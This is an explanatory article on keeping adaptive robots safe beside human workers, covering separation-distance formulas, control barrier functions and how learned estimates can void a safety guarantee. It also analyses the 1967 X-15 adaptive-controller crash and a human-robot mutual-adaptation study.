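# Adapting robot behaviour safely to changing human partners and environments

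## What adapts, what is guaranteed, and how adaptation can break a guarantee

In human–robot collaboration, robots work in spaces they share with people, such as a factory bench where an arm hands parts to the worker beside it. Many of these robots adapt, meaning that they change their behaviour during use in response to what they have observed. They estimate how fast a particular worker moves, how heavy a load is or how a task usually unfolds, and act on the estimate. The same robots often have a safety guarantee, which is a proof or a statistical bound that a stated harm will not occur, or will occur rarely, if stated assumptions about the robot, the person and the surroundings hold. Adaptation can make those assumptions false, and so can a change to which the robot fails to adapt.

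Suppose a robot arm at an assembly station stops when a worker comes too close. For some weeks the same person works there and never approaches faster than 0.8 metres per second. The robot's software records this and lets the arm keep moving until the worker is quite near, so the arm stops less often and the station produces more parts. Then a second worker takes over the shift and approaches at 1.6 metres per second. The proof that the arm stops in time relies on an approach speed of at most 0.8 metres per second, so it does not cover the second worker, even though the proof contains no mistake and nothing in the arm has broken.

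### The protective separation distance

Engineers have a standard way to work out how near is too near. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the gap between person and robot, and the robot slows or stops so that the gap never falls below a protective separation distance. When the sensors detect that the worker has reached that distance, the worker keeps walking. The arm also keeps moving until its controls have reacted, and then it brakes. The gap at the moment of detection must therefore be at least as long as everything the two of them cover before the arm stands still. Leaving out the allowances for sensor error, that is

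S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s

where

- v_h is the speed at which the person approaches the robot, and v_r the speed at which the robot approaches the person;
- T_r is the reaction time, from detection to the start of braking;
- T_s is the stopping time, from the start of braking to standstill;
- S_s is the distance that the robot covers while it brakes.

Suppose the arm moves at 1.0 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s, and then stops in 0.3 s over 0.15 m. The second worker, who walks at 1.6 m/s, covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m in that time. The robot moves 0.10 m while it reacts and 0.15 m while it brakes, so S is 0.89 m. If the robot instead uses the 0.8 m/s it learned from the first worker, the person's distance halves and S falls to 0.57 m, which is 0.32 m too short for the second worker. If that worker crosses the 0.57 m line and keeps walking straight at the arm, and the arm brakes steadily, the two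 meet about 0.23 s later, while the arm is still moving at a little over half its original speed.

The formula is a shortened form of the one in ISO 10218-2, the international standard for robot cells. In the current edition, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), clause 5.14.5 covers speed and separation monitoring, and Annex L, which is binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard, covers the separation distance. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the old and new editions in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* and traced the annex to ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification that had previously only supplemented the standard. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the full formula in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, a survey of robot safety and governance. It has three more terms: C, an allowance for how far a hand or foot can intrude before the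 sensors detect it, and Z_d and Z_r, allowances for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. Their illustrative total for the three is 0.33 m. With that added, the arm needs 1.22 m instead of 0.89 m, but the shortfall for the second worker stays at 0.32 m because the learned speed affects only the first term.

The figure of 1.6 m/s comes from a companion standard, ISO 13855, which sets approach speeds at 1.6 m/s for a walking body and 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand or arm, as *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains. The standard was designed to protect people like the second worker. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) used a lower maximum human speed, 0.8 m/s, because of the size of the workspace. With that robot's total reaction and stopping time of 0.23 s, this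 choice shortened the separation distance by about 0.18 m. Basing the limit on the size of the workspace may be right or wrong, but the limit doesn't depend on who is present, as a speed learned from one worker does.

A robot can also recompute S from moment to moment. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) allows either this or a fixed worst-case value. Its experiment used the fixed value, in which the person's share alone was 0.85 m. A recomputed S can use the arm's present speed instead of its top speed without reducing safety, because the robot measures and controls its own speed, but it cannot control how fast the person will walk in the next half second.

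ISO 10218-2 applies to industrial workplaces from which employers exclude the public, and it does not cover the hazards that arise when a robot drives around on a mobile platform. The same arithmetic is useful for thinking about a quadcopter near a pedestrian, but the standard therefore does not apply to that case.

### What can adapt

"The robot adapts" can mean at least four things at the assembly station, and they enter the sum in different places.

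The robot's human model, its description of what a person is likely, or able, to do next, can change. In the simplest case the model is a single number, v_h. A model of what the worker is likely to do helps the arm place a part where the worker will want it, but the separation distance must be calculated from what the worker is able to do. The trouble in the example began when an estimate of what the worker was likely to do was used in that calculation.

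The robot can also revise its estimate of its own dynamics, meaning how its body responds to commands. This depends on the weight of the part in the gripper, the friction in the joints and the force the brakes can apply, which together determine T_s and S_s. The third thing that can adapt is the policy, the rule by which the robot chooses its next action from what it observes. A new policy may move the arm along a different path, move it faster, which raises v_r, or need more computing time, which lengthens T_r. Finally, software can adapt the safety limit itself by shortening S or relaxing some other margin when experience suggests that it is too cautious.

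Chen's doctoral thesis, *Rethinking Robot Safety* (2026), uses a similar division. The controller pursues an objective that may vary with human preferences, subject to safety constraints and to dynamics that may drift. One of the thesis's methods infers a person's objective from short demonstrations, and another updates the safety certificate, the mathematical object that proves the controller safe, in real time as the dynamics change. So a limit can adapt and still be safe. If the arm carries a heavier part and brakes more slowly, the limit should change, and a proof can cover the change as long as it covers how the robot arrives at the new value.

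Where a robot stores what it has learned also affects how easily engineers can check it. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, distinguish three cases. New observations can change the robot's estimates, and so its next action, without changing the underlying model. The robot can store records or skills in a memory. Training can also change the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns observations into actions. They write that the new version then needs validation before release. An engineer can inspect the first worker's 0.8 m/s directly if it is in a settings file, but if it is spread across the parameters of a large network, there may be no single number to find. Legislation has begun to refer to such changes too. The EU Machinery Regulation uses the term "self-evolving behaviour", which it does not define, for machine behaviour that arises from machine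 learning.

The usual way to combine adaptation with a guarantee is to let the policy learn inside verified bounds, which are limits on behaviour that engineers have checked in advance or that the system checks at every step, whatever the policy proposes. For example, an arm can learn a quicker way to pass a part without losing any protection, as long as it still stops at 0.89 m. If that stopping distance also adapts, there is no backup unless someone has set a second limit.

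### Reachable sets, safe sets and filters

Reachable sets can describe robots other than bench-mounted arms and dangers that do not lie along a straight line. A reachable set contains all the states that a person or robot could be in after a given time. In the 0.4 s that the arm needs to react and stop, a person who can move at up to 1.6 m/s in any direction could end up anywhere within 0.64 m of where they stood. The arm can travel at most 0.25 m in that time if it brakes. The two distances add up to the protective distance of 0.89 m, the gap at which the two sets cannot yet meet. If the assumed human speed is cut to 0.8 m/s, the person's set shrinks to a circle with a radius of 0.32 m and a quarter of the area. The second worker can still reach the floor between the small circle and the large one, but the robot calculates as if that floor were empty.

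A safe set contains the situations from which the robot can avoid the stated harm indefinitely. A situation can therefore lie outside the safe set before any harm has occurred. For example, if an arm is moving at full speed half a metre from a worker who is walking towards it, there may be no command left that prevents a collision. The safe set also depends on how the harm is defined. If the harm is a moving arm striking a person, an arm at rest is always in the safe set, because it can stay at rest. But if any contact counts as harm, being at rest is not always enough, because a person can walk into the arm.

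A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors. It passes the policy's action if the action is safe and otherwise changes or replaces it. Yang and colleagues recommend such a layer because engineers cannot in general show that a learned policy will never propose something unsafe. In the version they describe, the filter searches at every control step for the command closest to the policy's own that satisfies the safety condition. The last resort is a fallback, an action sequence already checked to be safe, which for an arm is normally braking to a stop. Some designs omit the small corrections and let the learned controller run freely until the robot nears the edge of the states from which the fallback can still ensure safety, then switch to the fallback.

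A filter can be no better than its estimate of the safe set. Engineers can write the set down by hand for simple systems, as with the 0.89 m. For robots with many joints, finding the set takes a great deal of computation, and Chen treats an imperfect answer as inevitable. Part of the thesis concerns what a humanoid's controller should do when no action satisfies all of its many constraints.

### The control barrier condition

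A protective distance is a line: on one side of it the arm may move, and on the other it must stop. A control barrier function turns the line into a slope. It is a numerical safety margin, h, whose rate of decrease the controller limits so that the margin never falls below zero. Let h be the distance between person and robot over and above the permitted minimum. The condition is

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and γ is a constant that the engineer chooses, in units of "per second". The margin may shrink, but the less of it there is, the more slowly it may do so. If the condition holds at every moment, the margin after t seconds is at least its starting value times e^(−γt), which gets ever smaller without reaching zero.

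At h = 1.0 m and γ = 1 per second, the combined motion of the robot and the person may shrink the margin at no more than 1.0 m/s. If the person approaches at 0.8 m/s, the robot may approach at no more than 0.2 m/s. At h = 0.5 m the limit falls to 0.5 m/s, so if the person is still approaching at 0.8 m/s, the robot has to back away at 0.3 m/s or faster.

The second worker's speed of 1.6 m/s exceeds the allowance by itself. At h = 1.0 m the arm would have to retreat at 0.6 m/s, and if there is a wall behind it, no command satisfies the condition. The fallback in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) is for this case. The controller brakes as hard as the motors allow whenever it finds no safe action. The barrier condition still fails for as long as the person keeps approaching, but braking serves the more modest aim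 that no moving arm should hit anyone, provided the arm stops in time.

The problem is worse if the filter uses the wrong speed for the person. If the speed in its human model is set to 0.8 m/s, the filter lets the arm advance at 0.2 m/s, because the condition permits the margin to shrink at 1.0 m/s. When the second worker approaches at 1.6 m/s, the margin shrinks at 1.8 m/s, even though the software still solves its inequality correctly at every step.

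Parma and colleagues describe a larger γ as letting the robot approach the minimum distance more aggressively before the filter intervenes, and a smaller γ as making it brake earlier. Their h is the smallest distance that would occur if the robot began a worst-case stop now, minus the 0.25 m minimum. They use this instead of the current distance because an arm moving at 1.0 m/s cannot slow to 0.2 m/s instantly. To predict the smallest distance, they assume that the person's acceleration stays constant while the arm brakes. They acknowledge that real people move less smoothly than this, and rely on the 0.25 m minimum and a fresh prediction 500 times a second to compensate. This is a reasonable engineering judgement, but it makes the guarantee depend on one more assumption about the person.

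The finer calculation greatly increased output in their simulations. In 15,000 seconds of pick-and-place work, an arm under conventional monitoring completed 41 laps because it kept stopping. With one of the two barrier-based controllers, it completed 994, though it strayed much further from its planned path than with the other. Gains this large will always tempt some people to replace a cautious number with a measured one.

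### Four ways in which a guarantee fails

All these guarantees have the form "if the assumptions hold, the harm does not occur". A robot can therefore injure someone even when the proof is correct, and this can happen in four ways.

The assembly station shows the simplest way adaptation can break a guarantee, which is by replacing a worst-case value with a learned one. More data from the same worker would only partly help. Suppose that the first worker walks up to the bench 300 times and never exceeds 0.8 m/s. Even if the approaches are independent, at 95% confidence the rate of faster approaches could still be as high as one in a hundred, or one a day at a bench with a hundred approaches a day. This bound also doesn't apply to the second worker. That is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build or calibrate a system and the data it receives in use. Statistical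 guarantees are directly vulnerable to distribution shift, including those of conformal prediction, a method that uses past prediction errors to set error margins that cover a chosen share of cases.

A robot cell can use learning to become more productive without changing its worst-case safety assumptions. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, put cameras into two working factory cells and recorded where people stood and walked over several shifts. Each cell had a protective field, an area of floor in which a person's presence stops the robot. A large field lets the robot run fast but also stops it for passers-by. A smaller one causes fewer stops but, unless the robot brakes harder, forces it to run more slowly. The software replayed the recorded traffic against a few permissible field sizes, counted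 the stops each would have caused, and weighed them against the lost speed. In one cell it proposed cutting the safety distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. The human speed in the calculation stayed at 1.6 m/s, and a safety engineer had to review the proposal before anyone could use it. Because every field the software could choose was acceptable under worst-case assumptions, wrong camera data would only lose the factory cycle time. This design is more instructive than the 9% average rise in productivity, which should carry little weight because it comes from two cells whose full data the companies keep confidential.

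A guarantee can also fail because the world changes after the robot or its engineers have learned the relevant numbers. Yang and colleagues point out that heat, load, wear and dirty sensors change every quantity in the separation formula. In their worked example, a robot starts with a required distance of 1.90 m, including the sensor allowances. Then its reaction time grows by 60 milliseconds, its braking weakens from 2.0 to 1.2 m/s², and its position error grows by 0.10 m. The required distance rises to 2.86 m, with the weaker brakes accounting for 0.70 m of the increase. At a measured gap of 2.0 m, the robot passes a check against the old figure but is 0.86 m too close.

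A robot with fixed settings fails in the same way, and one that kept re-estimating its brakes would do better, so adaptation itself is not the cause here. Adaptation does add the risk that a robot keeps using a number it learned after that number has stopped being right. A guarantee can also fail without any physical change. In another of their examples, a robot succeeds in 98% of easy situations and 86% of hard ones, with two other kinds in between. When hard situations grow from 5% to 20% of the work, mostly replacing easy ones, overall success falls from 96.2% to about 94.3%, which breaks a 95% guarantee even though the policy and hardware are unchanged.

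People also change in response to the robot. The first worker's 0.8 m/s was observed over weeks beside an arm that stopped at 0.89 m. Perhaps the worker walked slowly because hurrying set off a stop and wasted time. If so, letting the arm keep going until 0.57 m removes the reason for walking slowly. The robot's adaptation has then invalidated the observation it was based on, and even the first worker is no longer safe. Gao and colleagues make the general point that a robot's actions change both its surroundings and the observations available for its later decisions. Recorded data cannot reveal this effect. Parma and colleagues ran all their controllers against the same recordings of human movement. This makes the comparison fair, but nobody in the recordings could react to an arm that swerved or sped up. The replayed factory traffic has the same limitation, since replaying it means assuming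 that people would have walked the same routes around a smaller field. If that assumption is wrong, the productivity forecast will be poor, but the safety calculation does not rely on those routes.

Finally, a software update can break a guarantee by changing the policy for which engineers tuned a filter or a monitor (a component that watches for signs that an assumption has stopped holding). In principle, a filter's bounds should hold whatever the policy proposes, but in practice the numbers inside it often come from tests of one particular combination of policy, computer and body. Yang and colleagues imagine a camera update that leaves a robot's success rate at 96% but lengthens the slowest 1% of its control cycles from at least 72 to at least 128 milliseconds, past a deadline of 100. Anyone who looked only at the success rate would approve the update. At the speeds in the assembly example,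 56 milliseconds of extra reaction time add about 0.15 m to the separation distance that the arm needs. In a humanoid, stopping depends even more closely on the policy, because the robot has to keep its balance while it stops. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* reports that the stopping time depends on the balancing policy and on the phase of the step. A new balancing policy therefore changes the stopping time, and the old separation distance is no longer justified.

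A monitor is more vulnerable than a filter to a change in policy. If engineers set its alarm by how often the filter had to correct the old policy, a bolder policy may trigger it constantly, and one that fails in a new way may never trigger it. Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 adds requirements for checksums, which reveal whether a file has changed, and for protecting safety settings against unauthorised changes. A checksum would reveal that someone had changed a distance from 0.89 m to 0.57 m, but not that a new policy had made 0.89 m too short.

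## The adaptive flight controller in the X-15 crash of 1967

On 15 November 1967 an X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew to the edge of space, broke up over California, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. An adaptive controller was moving the aircraft's tail surfaces at the time. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the first and only aerospace accident to kill a crew member aboard a vehicle with such a controller. Second-by-second records of most of the flight show that the adaptation went wrong in two opposite directions within four minutes.

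### What the controller adapted

A B-52 bomber released the X-15 from under its wing at an altitude of about 14 km, and the X-15 then climbed under rocket power and glided back to land. At the top of the climb the air was so thin that the tail surfaces did almost nothing, while in dense air at high speed a small deflection had a large effect. The effect of a deflection depends on dynamic pressure, which is half the air's density times the square of the speed. On this aircraft's flights, dynamic pressure ranged from practically zero to about 90,000 newtons per square metre.

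The controller, Minneapolis-Honeywell's MH-96, compared the rate of pitch or roll that the pilot commanded with the rate that the aircraft achieved, and moved the tail in proportion to the difference, by a factor called the gain. With a gain of 0.5, for example, an error of 10 degrees per second moves the tail by 5 degrees. The aircraft responds sluggishly and its wobbles die away slowly if the gain is too low, and it oscillates if the gain is too high, because each correction overshoots. So when a dive makes the tail ten times as effective, the gain should fall to about a tenth of its previous value.

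Engineers can measure airspeed and altitude and look up the gain in a table. The MH-96 instead found its gain by trial. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how it raised the gain until the system began to oscillate on the verge of instability, at what engineers call the critical gain, and then tried to stay there. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, explain the signal it used. A filter picked out the part of the control signal near the frequency at which the loop of electronics and actuators oscillates when its gain is too high. A circuit measured the amplitude A of that part and compared it with a fixed reference:

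gain error = A − A_ref

Small motors turned the gain down when the result was positive and up when it was negative. This method needed no air data or accurate prior knowledge of the aerodynamics, which was very useful in an aircraft whose response changed so much and so quickly. The controller also brought in small rocket thrusters when the gain was high, because a high gain meant that the tail had little air to work against.

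Only the third X-15 had this controller. In dense air, its pilots rated the aircraft about the same as the two with fixed gains. They preferred it in thin air and during re-entry because the controller damped oscillations before the heavy deceleration began.

The weakness was in the signal used to set the gain. Thompson and Welsh list turbulence, structural vibration, electrical noise and the pilot's own stick movements as things that could raise A and lower the gain unnecessarily. The gain could also rise when it should have dropped. A large, slow signal could push the electronics to their limit, where an amplifier passes on a small, fast oscillation less well. A then fell, and the gain rose past its critical value. They write that the gain was away from its critical value more often than not, though usually without consequence.

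### The last flight

According to the timeline in Barshi, Statler and Orr's *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, the B-52 released the X-15 at 10:30:07. One minute later, at an altitude of about 27 km, the motor of an experiment in the right wingtip began to arc. The experiment was on its first high-altitude flight, and management had not required environmental tests because the equipment did not count as flight-critical. The arcing disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for 2 minutes and 46 seconds. Adams reported warning lights for the flight-data computer and the instruments. According to Thompson and Welsh, the electrical noise repeatedly drove the controller's gains below the critical level and slowed their return.

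At 10:31:40 Adams began a planned rocking of the wings so that a camera could scan the horizon. NASA's biography *Michael J. Adams* says that the rocking was two or three times too large and that a slow drift in heading followed. At 10:32:28 he reported losing his pitch and roll dampers. When the aircraft reached its peak of 81 km (266,000 feet), its nose pointed 15 degrees to the right of its course. The drift paused, then resumed, and within 30 seconds the aircraft was descending with its nose at right angles to its flight path. At about 70 km, as the air began to thicken, it went into a spin at Mach 5, which Adams reported by radio at 10:34:01.

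Engineers knew nothing about how an X-15 spins at supersonic speed and had no recovery technique to recommend. Adams held the controls against the rotation. After three turns, the aircraft came out of the spin at about 36 km and entered an inverted dive. According to the biography, he then had a good chance of rolling upright and landing.

Seven seconds after the spin ended, the tail surfaces began to swing back and forth to the ends of their travel at their maximum rate, 26 degrees per second. The gain should have been dropping quickly as the aircraft fell into denser air, but it stayed high. The biography says the oscillation prevented the gain changer from "reducing pitch", which must mean the pitch gain, since the gain changer adjusts only gains. NASA's 1971 report describes the mechanism from this and similar incidents. Saturated electronics hid the signal that would have lowered the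 gain, the loop became unstable, and the oscillation grew until the actuators could move no faster, after which it sustained itself. Because the same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, saturation in one left no surface movement available to control the other.

The aircraft broke up at 10:34:54, near 20 km, under loads of more than 15 g vertically and 8 g sideways. That was 4 minutes and 47 seconds after launch. (The biography's figure of 10 minutes and 35 seconds cannot be squared with the timeline.)

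### How much of this was the controller's doing

A caption in Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight* attributes to a NASA report the view that the aircraft crashed "due to a stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller". Without the word "stable", this fairly describes the last 17 seconds, but it explains little of the preceding four and a half minutes.

The sources differ only in detail about those last seconds. Barshi and colleagues attribute the breakup to structural loads from the oscillating surfaces. The 1971 report puts more weight on the loss of damping, which let the motions left over from the spin continue until the structure failed. In both accounts, Adams had recovered from the spin, but the controller prevented him from making use of the recovery.

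The controller probably also worsened the effects of the electrical fault during the climb. Noise lowered the gain, and a low gain could disengage the thrusters at an altitude where they were the main means of control. Barshi and colleagues describe Adams flying the wing-rocking manoeuvre with thrusters that cut in and out, and conclude that he had no reliable control while the disturbance lasted. Noise could not have lowered the gain of a fixed-gain system, though it could have upset the system in other ways.

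The heading error had more to do with the displays and the people watching them. The main attitude instrument had one mode for normal flying and another for an occasional precision task. Adams had selected the precision mode, but the evidence suggests that after switching to manual thruster control, he responded to the instrument as if it were in the normal mode. The control room had no heading display, but it did have other warnings. The telemetry had turned erratic a minute after launch, and the ground controller had acknowledged Adams's report of the warning lights. He still told Adams that he was in "real good shape" 14 seconds before Adams said the aircraft felt "squirrelly". Barshi and colleagues think the flight could very likely have been saved if ground control had aborted it when those warnings appeared.

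Adams's state is the most disputed part of the accident. The accident board blamed distraction, misreading of the display and possible vertigo, and recommended screening pilots for vertigo and putting a heading display in the control room. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation had affected his flying during the climb or the experiments, and pointed instead to an extremely heavy workload. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) likewise argue in *The X-15 3-65 Accident* that the electrical, control and instrument failures shaped his decisions. Listing "pilot error" as a separate cause would therefore partly count those failures twice.

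Adams was also supposed to switch off the MH-96 when he took manual control of the thrusters at 10:33:05, but he apparently forgot. Barshi and colleagues say that switching it off would probably have prevented the final oscillation. But the oscillation began 92 seconds after he took manual control, following a spin, and a safeguard is weak if it depends on a busy person remembering to flip a switch.

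### The reanalysis with a modern adaptive law

The MH-96 had no proof of stability, so the crash did not strictly break a guarantee. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) asked what would have happened with an adaptive controller that had such a proof. An earlier conference version, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), describes their simulation in detail.

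The researchers built a model of the aircraft that could move and rotate in all directions, and connected it to a reconstruction of the MH-96 adaptive controller. In place of a pilot, an automatic loop corrected errors in speed and altitude. Eighty seconds into the run, they simulated the electrical disturbance by suddenly cutting the effectiveness of the right-hand tail surface by 80%. The simulated aircraft's heading drifted, then hovered around 15 degrees off. Near the peak, the aircraft left its planned path and fell in a spinning dive, with the adaptive gains oscillating.

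They then replaced the MH-96 with a fixed design plus an adaptive correction. The fixed part used gains worked out in advance for ten points along the planned trajectory. The surface command was

u = u₀ + θᵀω

where u₀ is the command from the fixed part, ω lists the measured motions of the aircraft with a constant 1 added, and θ holds the numbers that adapt. They changed according to

dθ/dt = −Γ ω e_uᵀ P B sign(Λ) − (a term that limits θ)

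Here Γ sets the speed of adaptation, P is a matrix from the stability proof, B describes how the surfaces act on the aircraft, and Λ describes how much of their effectiveness remains. The law uses only the sign of Λ, so it does not require an estimate of how badly a surface has failed. The limiting term is zero until θ reaches a set size, and then acts to reduce θ.

The important quantity is e_u, the difference between the aircraft's motion and that of a reference model, minus the part that arises only because a control surface has reached the end of its travel. Without that subtraction, the controller would adapt harder in response to errors caused by a surface that can move no further. The stability proof uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like measure of error whose growth the adaptive law limits as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

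The new controller completed the manoeuvre almost as well with the same fault as with no fault, although the damaged surface could move only the equivalent of 6 degrees instead of 30. The 2008 paper concludes that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely with such controllers, but the simulation does not support so strong a claim.

The simulated fault, a permanent loss of most of one tail surface, differs from the one that occurred, though it produces some of the same symptoms. In the flight, noise disturbed the electrical system and pushed the gains down, and the noise stopped eight seconds before Adams reported the spin. The model also did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin. The recovery matters most because the real controller did its worst damage after it. The paper says that no flight-recorder data were available and relies on the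 radio transcript for the order of events, but Thompson and Welsh had published a time history of the flight, including the pitch gain, in 1970.

The paper describes a model that limits how far the control surfaces can move, but it mentions no limit on how fast, and in the real dive the surfaces were moving at their maximum rate. The new control law likewise allows for limits on travel. It might have coped with a rate limit too, but the experiment does not show whether it would. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from adaptation either, because the replacement controller also measured more of the aircraft's motion and had a better fixed design underneath, and the paper reports no run with that fixed design alone.

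*Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* shows that a control law designed to handle control-surface failure and limited surface travel can survive a fault that defeats a reconstructed MH-96. This result is useful for understanding controllers, but it is only modest evidence about the accident, because no simulation of this kind could show what Adams would have done in a steadier aircraft with a misleading display and a ground controller telling him that all was well.

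### What applies to a robot beside a person

The fault in the MH-96's signal could easily recur in a factory. A robot arm might be designed to work faster and faster until its camera records too many close approaches by the worker. If a stack of boxes blocks the camera, the count falls and the arm speeds up. The designer has treated an absence of warnings as evidence of safety, which was also the flaw in the gain changer when saturation hid the oscillation. The arm should return to its cautious setting when a sensor is blocked or saturated.

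The accident also shows that a limit on adaptation is not enough if it suits only some conditions. The MH-96 had a single maximum gain, which suited thin air. In the saturation incidents described in the 1971 report, the pitch gain had been at that maximum, far above the critical value for the conditions. A robot arm's speed cap can fail in the same way if engineers checked it with an empty gripper and the arm now carries a heavy part.

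Adaptation can hide faults. In 65 flights the MH-96 had two persistent failures that affected its performance, and pilots noticed one of them. Maintenance technicians found eight other failed components that had made no difference in flight, partly because the remaining channel raised its gain to compensate. A robot arm that compensated for a worn joint without reporting it would likewise leave its human partner unaware of the wear. The 64 flights before the crash were also weak evidence of safety. Even if they are treated as independent trials, the absence of a fatal loss is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a loss rate as high as about one in twenty.

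Other features of the case do not apply to robots. A bench-mounted arm can usually brake to a stop, but an X-15 at 36 km could not, and NASA thought a re-entry from high altitude was unlikely to succeed without any stability augmentation. Switching off the adaptive part is therefore a much better fallback for the arm than it was for Adams. The MH-96's gains also rose and fell within seconds, and none of that adjustment was kept from one pilot to the next, unlike a walking speed that a robot has learned over weeks.

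The X-15 case differs most from that of a robot working with a human partner in the role of the person. Adams commanded the aircraft from inside it, and the MH-96 contained no model of a human. It received his stick movements as commands and, when they were sharp enough, as a disturbance that lowered the gain. The crash therefore provides no evidence about how well a robot can predict a partner, or about what happens when the partner is learning to predict the robot.

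## Sharing a task with a partner who also adapts

People change what they do as they learn how a robot behaves, so the robot's model of them can become outdated, as may have happened with the first worker at the assembly station. One response is to give the robot a model of how people adapt and have it use that model to plan. Another is to work out beforehand which actions are compatible with the task and let both partners choose among them.

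The best-known model of this kind, presented in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017), comes from a problem in which a person and HERB, a mobile robot with an arm, carry a table out of a room. They can turn the table so that the robot faces the door (Goal A) or faces away from it (Goal B). Goal A is better because it gives the robot's forward-facing sensor a clear view of the door, but the person doesn't know this and may prefer Goal B. If they turn in opposite directions, the table doesn't move. A robot that always gives way will end up with Goal B whenever the person initially prefers it, but one that never gives way may lose the person's trust.

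### The bounded-memory adaptation model

The model assumes that a person follows one of a few strategies, called modes. The table task has two modes, turning towards Goal A and turning towards Goal B. At each step the person looks back over the last k steps and notes which mode the robot has followed most often. The person then switches to the robot's mode with probability α, called their adaptability, and otherwise keeps their own. Adaptability ranges from 0, where the person never switches, to 1, where they switch at once. A small extra probability covers actions that fit neither mode.

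During the task, only the robot's estimate of α changes. The modes, the memory length k and the policy stay as the researchers computed them. The policy assigns an action to every combination of table position, recent history and estimate.

The limit on memory is based on Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, that people lack the time and mental capacity for perfectly rational decisions. It also keeps the calculation manageable, because the number of situations grows exponentially with k. A pilot study with 30 people and k = 1 showed that the choice of k matters. Sometimes the robot and the person each switched to the other's choice at the same time, and the person then went back to their original choice. Because the model covered only one previous step, the robot interpreted this return as the person following its lead and concluded that the person was adaptable, when returning to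 a first preference suggests the opposite. This happened in 23% of the samples and left some participants very dissatisfied.

With k = 3, the robot reached the right conclusion from the same sequence, and the researchers used that value in the main experiments. They could do so because they had noticed the failure, which the robot could not have detected by itself. It only estimated which value of α fitted best and did not check whether the model as a whole predicted the person well (a quadcopter discussed later does check this).

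### Inferring α while carrying the table

The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of α and revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule whenever the person has had a chance to switch. Each value's new probability is proportional to its old one multiplied by the chance that a person with that α would have done what this person did. For a refusal to switch,

P(α | refusal) ∝ (1 − α) × P(α)

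Suppose α is equally likely to be 0, 0.5 or 1. The chances of a refusal are then 1, 0.5 and 0. After one refusal, multiplying each chance by 1/3 gives 1/3, 1/6 and 0, and scaling these to add up to 1 gives updated probabilities of 2/3, 1/3 and 0. After a second refusal, the products are 2/3, 1/6 and 0, which scale to 0.8, 0.2 and 0.

| | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | Chance that the person switches next |
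|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| After one refusal | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
| After two refusals | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 1/10 |

The robot's decision depends on the last column. Suppose Goal A is worth 10 points and Goal B 8, and each refused step takes 4% off the pair's final score. After one refusal, the robot can give way and collect 8. If it tries once more and gives way only if the person refuses again, its expected score is 1/6 × 10 + 5/6 × 7.68, or about 8.07. This is more than 8, so it should try again. After two refusals, the expected score from trying again is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 7.68, or about 7.91, so it should give way.

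Nikolaidis and colleagues used a solver to do this for the whole task, looking many steps ahead. With five possible values of α from 0 to 1 and 734 combinations of table angle and recent modes, their planner had 3,670 states. Such a planner is called a mixed-observability Markov decision process because the robot can observe some parts of the state (the table) but must infer others (α).

A planner like this may also act partly to learn. In the experiments, the robot always began by turning towards Goal A, and it learned something about α from the person's response. Nikolaidis and colleagues point out that in a longer task, the robot might disagree with a person who was already doing the right thing, because it would lose little by disagreeing at that stage and would learn from the response. This is harmless with buttons on a screen, but when a person is holding the other end of a heavy table,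 someone should decide beforehand which kinds of test are acceptable.

### The experiments

All of the table-carrying experiments took place online, with American participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first experiment (n = 69), participants clicked a button to choose which way to turn the table. If the robot had chosen the same direction, they saw a video of the table turning. Otherwise, the table stayed still and they saw a message about the disagreement. To make Goal B attractive, the researchers told participants that the table started out slightly turned towards it, and excluded anyone who still preferred Goal A.

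Each participant worked with one of three robots. A fixed robot always turned towards Goal A. A mutually adaptive robot used the planner. A cross-trained robot learned the person's preference by swapping roles with them for a round, and then followed that preference. Of the 23 people who worked with the mutually adaptive robot, 13 (57%) switched to Goal A, compared with 6 of the 23 (26%) who worked with the cross-trained robot (p = 0.036). Everyone who worked with the fixed robot switched, because there was no other way to finish.

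Participants rated the mutually adaptive robot as more trustworthy than the fixed one on a five-point scale, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048), and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two groups. The mutually adaptive robot's trustworthiness ratings were no worse than the cross-trained robot's, within a margin of half a point. The planner got more people to the better goal than a robot that simply followed them, without measurably reducing trust. However, participants were paid 50 cents to click buttons for a few minutes, and none of them physically felt a robot pull a table against them.

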